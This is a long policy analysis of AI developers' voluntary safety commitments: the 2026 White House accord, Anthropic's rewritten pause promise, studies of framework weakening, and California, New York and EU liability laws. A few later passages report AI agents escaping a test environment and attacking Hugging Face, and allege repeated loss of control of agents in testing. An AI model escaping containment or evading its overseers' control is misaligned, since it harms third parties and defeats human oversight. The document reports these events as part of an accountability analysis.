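Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text sets no penalties, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signers agreed that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

Companies may still fear what the government could do. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force overseeing the accord told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The administration had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so the warning was credible. But the government could use the same powers against Microsoft or Amazon, which signed nothing. The threat may improve every company's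 behaviour, but it does not bind signers to their promises, because the penalty does not depend on breaking a promise.

Supporters see advantages in a voluntary approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Companies can also agree on voluntary commitments sooner than a deadlocked Congress can pass an AI law, and they can try different methods before a law requires one. Zuckerberg and Amodei each described the accord as a start.

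Critics doubt that promises without penalties can change companies that are racing each other. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Alex Pascal of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Han and colleagues' model of an AI race gives this view some support, since careless developers did better in it when punishment was weak.

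Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits, and would gain from rules that require accredited auditors. Her interest is a reason to be wary of her remedy, but it matters less for her point about the missing definitions, which any reader can confirm from the accord's four points.

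The accord compares fairly well with the 2023 pledges. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable. A board committee is more precise than "empowering trust and safety teams", a phrase from 2023, and five of the six signers train leading models, the accord's subject. The accord has made less progress on public verification, since none of its four points requires a company to publish an audit.

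### What the deadlines will reveal

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House now names SpaceX instead of xAI among the six. The table shows how much an observer would learn if a company met each deadline.

| Deadline | Promise | What meeting it would show | What it would leave open |
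|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Named staff have the job | Whether the team is new, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company has a contract with an outsider | What the auditor may examine, and whether the public sees the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | What the company plans and by when | Whether the controls will work |
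| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Written standards exist | How demanding they are, and whether current models meet them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Directors have discussed the accord | What they concluded |

The roadmap may prove the most useful of the five steps because a company has to announce it. Outsiders can then check whether the company missed its published dates, as the Midas Project did with xAI. The other four steps can take place in private, so observers will depend on the companies or the White House to confirm them.

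The companies set no date by which the auditor they hire must finish, which weakens what sounds like their largest concession. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report a year later, after releasing several more models. The promise about the board is even looser. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its committee meet, so a company whose committee does not meet has not clearly broken its promise.

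As with a refusal to sign, a missed deadline would probably be more informative than a kept one, because few companies of this size would fail to take such easy steps. If all six companies comply, as seems likely, observers will learn very little about how they differ.

Even full compliance would not show that the accord changed what the companies did. They gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors, which is not long to choose one and negotiate access to a secret model. Some had probably already chosen an evaluator or planned to extend a contract with one they had used before. Determining whether the accord changed the companies' behavior, or whether they signed because they already planned to do what it required, would take a record of the teams, auditors and board committees each company had on 29 September 2026, which the accord does not require them to provide.

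## Company promises to stop, and how they were rewritten

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if stated safeguards are not in place. Keeping it could mean that a large developer loses months of sales and falls behind competitors, whereas hiring an auditor or publishing a safety framework costs it little. Many safety frameworks contain some version of this promise. Anthropic's is the best documented because the company was the first to publish such a framework and has since openly withdrawn the promise.

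A pause commitment names a condition and a consequence, which gives outsiders some chance of recognising a breach. But it constrains the company only weakly, because a company that writes its own framework can usually rewrite it.

### Worth making, costly to keep

Suppose a promise to pause earns a developer trust worth $100 million, through easier hiring, loyal customers and goodwill from regulators. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will one day have to pause, which would cost it $300 million. Making the promise and keeping it is then worth $40 million on average (100 minus 20% of 300), so even a developer that intends to keep the promise has good reason to make it.

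When the moment comes, the developer already has the $100 million and compares only what each choice will cost from then on.

| Choice when the pause falls due | Cost at that point | Average value of the promise, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | $300m | $40m |
| Carry on and break the promise | $120m | $76m |
| Rewrite the promise, then carry on | $40m | $92m |

Rewriting the promise is the easiest choice here because the developer can present the change as an update, and nobody can accuse it of violating the text in force. Economists call it time inconsistency when a promise that was worth making is no longer worth keeping once it falls due. This can happen without any unexpected event, since the developer knew about the 20% chance from the start.

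Observers who foresee that a developer will rewrite its promise will not trust it. A sincere developer would therefore gain $40 million, instead of nothing, if it could make its promise impossible to change. If observers do not foresee the rewriting, the developer does best by seeming more tightly bound by its promise than it is.

If a company can rewrite its promise, the promise binds only if the expected penalty for breaking it and the cost of rewriting it are each at least as large as the gain from carrying on. In the example, raising the penalty for a breach from $120 million to $1 billion would not deter the company while it could still rewrite the promise for $40 million.

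A contract is harder to escape than a company's own policy, because the other party has to agree to any change. No outsider has to agree to changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give the public advance notice.

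A sincere company also has reasons to want the right to amend its promise. Nobody in 2023 could know exactly which safeguards a model built in 2026 would need, and a rigid promise might have forced a company to work on the wrong ones. The right to amend is therefore weak evidence about sincerity, as is the similar clause in the Seoul commitments.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

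The table shows how that promise changed.

| Version | Date | Position on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | If ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime; may relax safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; delay only in certain scenarios involving competitors |
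| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that the company remains free to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too |

The first softening drew little attention. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, found that version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the explicit sentence about pausing. The new version instead let the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve interim measures, provided that these gave the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. In its list of changes, Anthropic did not mention the new wording and described the update as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

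Whether the 2024 version still contained a pause commitment is partly a matter of interpretation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, treats the commitment as lasting until 2026, because Anthropic still described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also points to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. The exception in the first version was much narrower, covering cases such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

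Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, close to when a promise fell due. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. The company may have been correcting an unrealistic standard, but time inconsistency would also predict such a change.

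Earlier that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took questions at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he cited the policy as an example of the company's seriousness and contrasted its record with its rivals'. "So far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well," he said.

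That was a defensible description of the company's conduct. Anthropic had disclosed only minor lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. But nothing had yet required it to pause, so the survival of its promise to do so was little evidence that it would, and it had already softened the wording. About a year later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise.

### What replaced the promise to pause

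Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, are now industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

The company also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals. Anthropic (2026) calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company has met at least some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of the target date. Anthropic chose the goal, had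 "moderate confidence" of reaching it and judged the result itself, so this success is better evidence of the company's technical progress than of what it would sacrifice.

A promise to delay development and deployment in two scenarios remains in an appendix. Both scenarios involve "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

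- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs.

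In a third scenario, a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it in that case, but does not commit to a delay.

These conditions make the promise easier to keep. A company with a clear lead can slow down without being overtaken, and one that pauses only to match its rivals' safety standard loses less than one that pauses to meet a standard nobody else follows. In the numerical example, the cost of pausing might fall from $300 million to $30 million, less than the cost of rewriting the promise.

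The conditions also make the promise less likely to apply. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be about 33%. Even then, Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them. The company concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Outsiders would find it even harder to tell, so they would be unlikely to detect a breach.

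The later additions do little to change this. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it is free to pause, but this does not distinguish it from other developers, since any company can pause unless something prevents it. The promise in the July version to "strongly consider pausing" is slightly more specific, but no outsider could show that the company had failed to do so.

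### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI had added a condition about competitors the year before. According to Zhu, the 2025 version of its framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities ("High" or "Critical" in OpenAI's terms) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI mentioned this clause in its list of changes. Google DeepMind later also allowed comparisons with competitors to inform its decisions about releasing models.

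Such a clause protects a careful company from losing its market to a careless one. But if every developer has such a clause, a single careless release could free all the others to relax their safeguards, so the reliability of each company's promise depends on its least careful rival.

OpenAI's clause and the old Anthropic footnote start from strong safeguards and allow a company to relax them if a rival lacks equivalent ones. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic promises to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or other developers do the same. If a company knows exactly what its rivals are doing, the two approaches may lead to the same result. When it is unsure, only the older approach requires it to keep the strong safeguards. If every developer wrote its policy in the newer way, each could wait for the others to strengthen their safeguards first.

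### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gives three further reasons. Tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one would not persuade governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

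The argument about rivals is coherent, and Williams and Freund largely accept it, but it was already known in 2023, when METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out the idea behind such policies. METR predicted there that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. It also discussed the danger that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause for that case. The argument therefore explains why an unconditional promise might have been a mistake, but not what had changed since Anthropic made it.

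Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later led the rewriting at Anthropic, explains the change differently. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says it was mostly meant to correct design flaws. He does not think the political climate was a recent discovery, and he says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies.

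If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the business. Karnofsky therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Promises that depend on the promiser's own findings generally have this weakness. A heavier penalty makes the company less willing to break its word, but also less willing to find that the condition has been met. Removing the promise reduces that pressure but also removes the consequence. Another remedy would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

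Karnofsky also provides some of the best evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic. He believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without a very similar policy. That work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated because it was a public goal backed by the leadership. He thinks most of the pressure came from that goal and little from the threat of having to stop training. If he is right, the roadmap could preserve much of the old policy's effect. However, he helped design both the policy and the roadmap, and he admits he cannot be confident the roadmap will work.

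### People who relied on the promise

In the comments on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic had broken "a meaningful promise" that many people had relied on, including when making career decisions. Another said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He argued that a promise is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time.

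Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He suspects there is some truth in the claims that people relied on its promises, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who acted on it. No survey or other count establishes how many people relied on them.

Still, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He does not say how many had the pause commitment in mind. If even a few did, Anthropic received part of the benefit of its promise in advance, as in the numerical example, and those employees cannot easily take back the years they have worked there.

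Some people had not believed the promise. Before the 2026 change, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause. In a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever given the policy any credence. The footnote supported the sceptics, but employees' private statements seem to have persuaded some people more than the text did.

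### How often companies weaken their frameworks

Zhu's study shows that Anthropic is not unusual. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions, making 19 pairs of consecutive versions. The main analysis covers 12 pairs; the excluded pairs include five for which Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit. In the 12 pairs, Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and recorded every material change, such as a narrower scope or "will" becoming "may".

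Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, the share falls to a little under half of all material changes. The study gives every change the same weight, whether it drops a promise to pause or one item from a list of tests, so neither figure measures whether a framework became weaker overall.

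Zhu also checked whether developers told readers what they had changed. For eight of the 12 pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published none.

| Measure, for the eight pairs with an account | Share |
|---|---|
| Material changes the account did not fully identify | 64% |
| Material changes the account did not point to at all | 30% |
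| Weakenings not fully identified | 70% |
| Strengthenings not fully identified | 52% |
| Weakenings not pointed to at all | 33% |
| Strengthenings not pointed to at all | 30% |

The gap between the two stricter measures, 70% and 52%, suggests that companies are less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. They described weakenings more vaguely. For example, a company might announce that its requirements had become "less prescriptive" without listing them. But companies left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, so the gap almost disappears on the lenient measure. Zhu does not infer that anyone intended to hide the changes.

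Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and other runs and models of the same family checked it. Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no other person coded the documents independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, the distinction that separates 64% from 30%.

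Anthropic makes Claude, so its models were also assessing their own developer's policy. Their assessments did not obviously favour Anthropic, since leaving it out of the sample lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%.

Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause, but it did not list all the changes in that revision. Zhu found 86 material changes. In its account of the revision, Anthropic did not fully identify 58 of them and did not point to 27 at all. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of this revision, its largest.

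Such gaps matter for deterrence because a company faces few consequences for a rewrite that nobody notices. California and the European Union now require companies to explain revisions, but according to Zhu, neither requires them to list every changed commitment.

### How much the frameworks promised in the first place

A company can weaken a promise only if the promise was reasonably firm to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%.

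Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It was also often unclear who could make or veto the decision. They concluded that such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company's practice may be better or worse. They depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality, and also on the researchers' judgement. The benchmark came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so a different group might have chosen different criteria. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

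The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. Stelling and colleagues describe it as covering 33 indicators in six domains, including many practices outside the frameworks. This makes it more useful for comparing companies' overall approach to safety but less useful for judging a single promise, because a company could drop its pause commitment and make up the lost marks on other indicators.

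### What a withdrawn promise shows about the original

A company may withdraw a promise because it never meant to keep it, because circumstances changed, or because it faced little penalty for withdrawing. All three can be true at once, and withdrawal is stronger evidence of insincerity in some circumstances than in others.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have been sincere or insincere when it made its promise. In the table, 90% of insincere companies eventually withdraw, and the share of sincere companies that withdraw varies.

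| Situation | Sincere companies that withdraw | Chance that a company that withdraws was sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals make and keep similar promises | 10% | 10% |
| Rivals do not follow | 60% | 40% |
| Keeping the promise has become impossible | 90% | 50% |

Anthropic's case falls between the first two rows, and perhaps partly in the third. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, but both later revised theirs to allow comparisons with competitors. The most demanding security standard was unattainable, but Anthropic could have dropped only that requirement and kept a promise to pause on other grounds.

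The strongest evidence of insincerity is the gap between the assurances critics say Anthropic employees gave them and the footnote that allowed the company to relax its safeguards. However, Anthropic did a lot of work to meet its ASL-3 standard and has kept those protections. This is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company might have done the same if the work was affordable and helped it sell models.

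Changed circumstances explain less of the rewrite than they seem to, because competition and weak regulation were both foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic could less easily have foreseen how ambiguous the tests would be and how much the thresholds would distort its own decisions. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The promise was therefore close enough to taking effect for the burden of keeping it to matter, which fits time inconsistency better than surprise.

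The easiest conclusion to support is that the penalty for withdrawing the promise was too small to bind Anthropic. Its board could withdraw the promise on its own authority, and losing the trust of some supporters was not enough to prevent that. Observers who relied on the promise because it seemed binding were therefore mistaken, even if they were right to think the company was sincere in 2023.

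### Withdrawing in the open

An open withdrawal is in one respect more informative than the original promise, because companies want credit for being willing to stop and few want to admit that they might not. Anthropic gave up some of that credit when it said that it could not commit to following its own recommendations unilaterally, so its statement is more believable.

Williams and Freund think that openly withdrawing the promise was Anthropic's best available option. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind if it had to pause or used the escape clause. They prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They already thought a pause was unlikely, so the withdrawal changed their forecast of Anthropic's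 conduct less than it might have changed other people's.

The timing suggests candour, but only up to a point. Karnofsky argues that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a worse message, because rivals would have learned that a company can scrap such promises as soon as they become inconvenient. An early change also gives governments and employees time to adjust. But it is easier for the company too, because rewriting the policy when no model had clearly crossed the higher thresholds attracted less alarm than rewriting it just before a dangerous release would have.

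Karnofsky's explanation also applies to promises that other companies have not withdrawn. He does not believe that any leading AI company would unilaterally stop or significantly slow its development because of such a policy. If he is right, observers should lower their estimate of the chance that any developer whose framework still contains a pause commitment would keep it, and Anthropic's rivals may be getting credit for a promise that has not yet become hard to keep.

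Anthropic has since held back a model, though it had made no general promise to do so. On 30 November 2026 it announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security, and Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a delay to the model's release. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) describes it as a delay to pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, and so to development itself.

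In his essay that month, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The delay shows that a company may slow down without having promised to. The old policy might have required a much bigger step, since Karnofsky thought meeting the higher standards could mean pausing for years.

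## Legal force: when breaking a promise carries a penalty

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree. Lawmakers can discourage companies from breaking such promises by requiring them to write their own rules and penalising those that ignore them. California, New York and the European Union have done something like this for the most advanced AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian version as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to check them.

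### What the laws require

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The companies must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model.

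New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One difference is that a company's framework in New York must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" the subject. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

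The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter send their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models to the Commission's AI Office. They also make something close to a pause commitment, agreeing to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves.

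| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Breach | Ignoring one's own framework, missing documents or incident reports, misleading statements | The same | Infringing the AI Act |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
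| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

Both American laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Breaking the EU code is not an offence in itself, but a company that departs from it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

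### What a $1 million fine can deter

Suppose a company's framework promises a month of extra testing, and the company could earn $100 million by skipping it and releasing the model early. If the chance of detection is 50%, the total penalty must be at least $200 million to satisfy the deterrence condition. The table shows how much of that $200 million the largest possible fine would cover. The EU row assumes a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion.

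| Law | Largest fine | Left for reputation and other losses |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1m | $199m |
| New York, a repeat violation | $3m | $197m |
| California, if each of 30 days counted as a violation | $30m | $170m |
| European Union | $600m | Nothing |

In the first row, the fine is only 0.5% of the necessary penalty, and reputational damage has to make up the rest. The third row is speculative because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations when a breach continues for weeks.

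California's legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. New York's amendments cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even under California's original maximum, $190 million of the penalty in the example would have had to come from damage to reputation.

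The maximum EU fine would be enough on its own if the chance of detection were at least 17%. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the actual fine could be lower. If it were a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, reputational damage would have to make up the remaining $140 million.

A reputational loss of $199 million is plausible for a company of this size, since it equals about 1% of a year's revenue. The law may also make such a loss more likely, because a court finding that a company broke its own framework is harder to dismiss than a watchdog's accusation, and because SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against safety staff who report violations. These effects on detection and reputation probably matter more than the fine.

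SB 53 does much less to stop a company from rewriting its promise. A company that shortens its testing period has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the change can take effect before the public hears of it. The justification only has to explain the change, though a dishonest one might violate the ban on misleading statements. In the EU, a company that weakens its framework must still manage serious risks under the AI Act.

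### The first disputes in California

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

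Such ambiguity makes a breach harder to prove, even when the facts are public. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, which is a further obstacle. In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second accusation, which should be easier to prove because it concerns missing documents rather than the meaning of a disputed sentence. It said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

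A far more serious event also exposed a gap in the law. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Legislators had narrowed these categories while debating the bill.

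In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. A company recovering from an embarrassing incident has reason to make such a request whether or not it is careful, so the request is close to cheap talk. OpenAI would have given a more informative signal by voluntarily providing the state with a full account of its incidents. The attorney general alleges that it instead refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

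### Misleading customers

That allegation is part of a lawsuit California brought in November 2026, after subpoenaing OpenAI in late September. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but ignored its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

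No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI disputes them and says it has published technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California v. OpenAI*, a summary of the case by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau.

Ordinary consumer law could cost OpenAI more than SB 53 could. California's unfair-competition statute allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation. If a court counted 100,000 customers, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, more than the $200 million needed in the example above. A court can also order a company to change its practices.

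Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against deceptive practices, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability could deter a chief executive even when a small fine on the company would not, because the person who decides on a release would bear some of the penalty.

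### Misleading investors

A company that sells shares to the public can also be liable under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933. People who buy shares covered by an offering document can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of shares, and the price falls by 5% when investors learn of a false safety statement in the offering document. The company could owe up to $500 million, which is 500 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

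Anthropic made a statement of this kind about its own safety policy in an amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, filed before its share offering. It said that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The legal setting makes this statement more credible than a blog post. A US statute protects many company forecasts from lawsuits, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Investors who sued over a forecast would still struggle to win, since an honest opinion that turns out wrong is usually not a misstatement. They would have to show, for instance, that Anthropic did not believe the forecast or left out facts that undercut it.

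The statement is less clearly a costly signal. Crossing such a threshold could have forced a pause under the old policy, but Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0, crossing this one commits Anthropic only to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Investors may also welcome news that AI is speeding up a company's research, even if regulators find it alarming. The statement is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its progress, but weak evidence of what it would give up for safety.

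Investor liability also protects the wrong people for this purpose, because it compensates shareholders for a fall in the share price. They may never have a reason to sue over a dangerous shortcut that raises profits.

### A duty for everyone and a code for volunteers

Once every large developer has to publish a framework, publishing one no longer helps outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones, even if SB 53 makes all of them more careful. Outsiders can still learn something about a company from a breach, or from precautions that go beyond the legal minimum.

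An optional code can sort companies because they can refuse to sign it. The EU code is unusual because refusing does not exempt a company from the AI Act or its fines. Signing gives a company a clearer way to show compliance, and the Commission takes its commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that refuse have to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signing is easiest for a company whose practices already resemble the code, which is roughly what Spence's condition requires.

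Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in full in the summer of 2025. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach".

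xAI's choice is easier to interpret because it separated the subjects. It shows that a company could reject the copyright rules and still accept the safety chapter. Meta could have done the same, so an objection to copyright rules cannot be the whole explanation for its refusal. But xAI's signature does not reveal much about how careful it is, since the AI Act would have required it to manage serious risks anyway.

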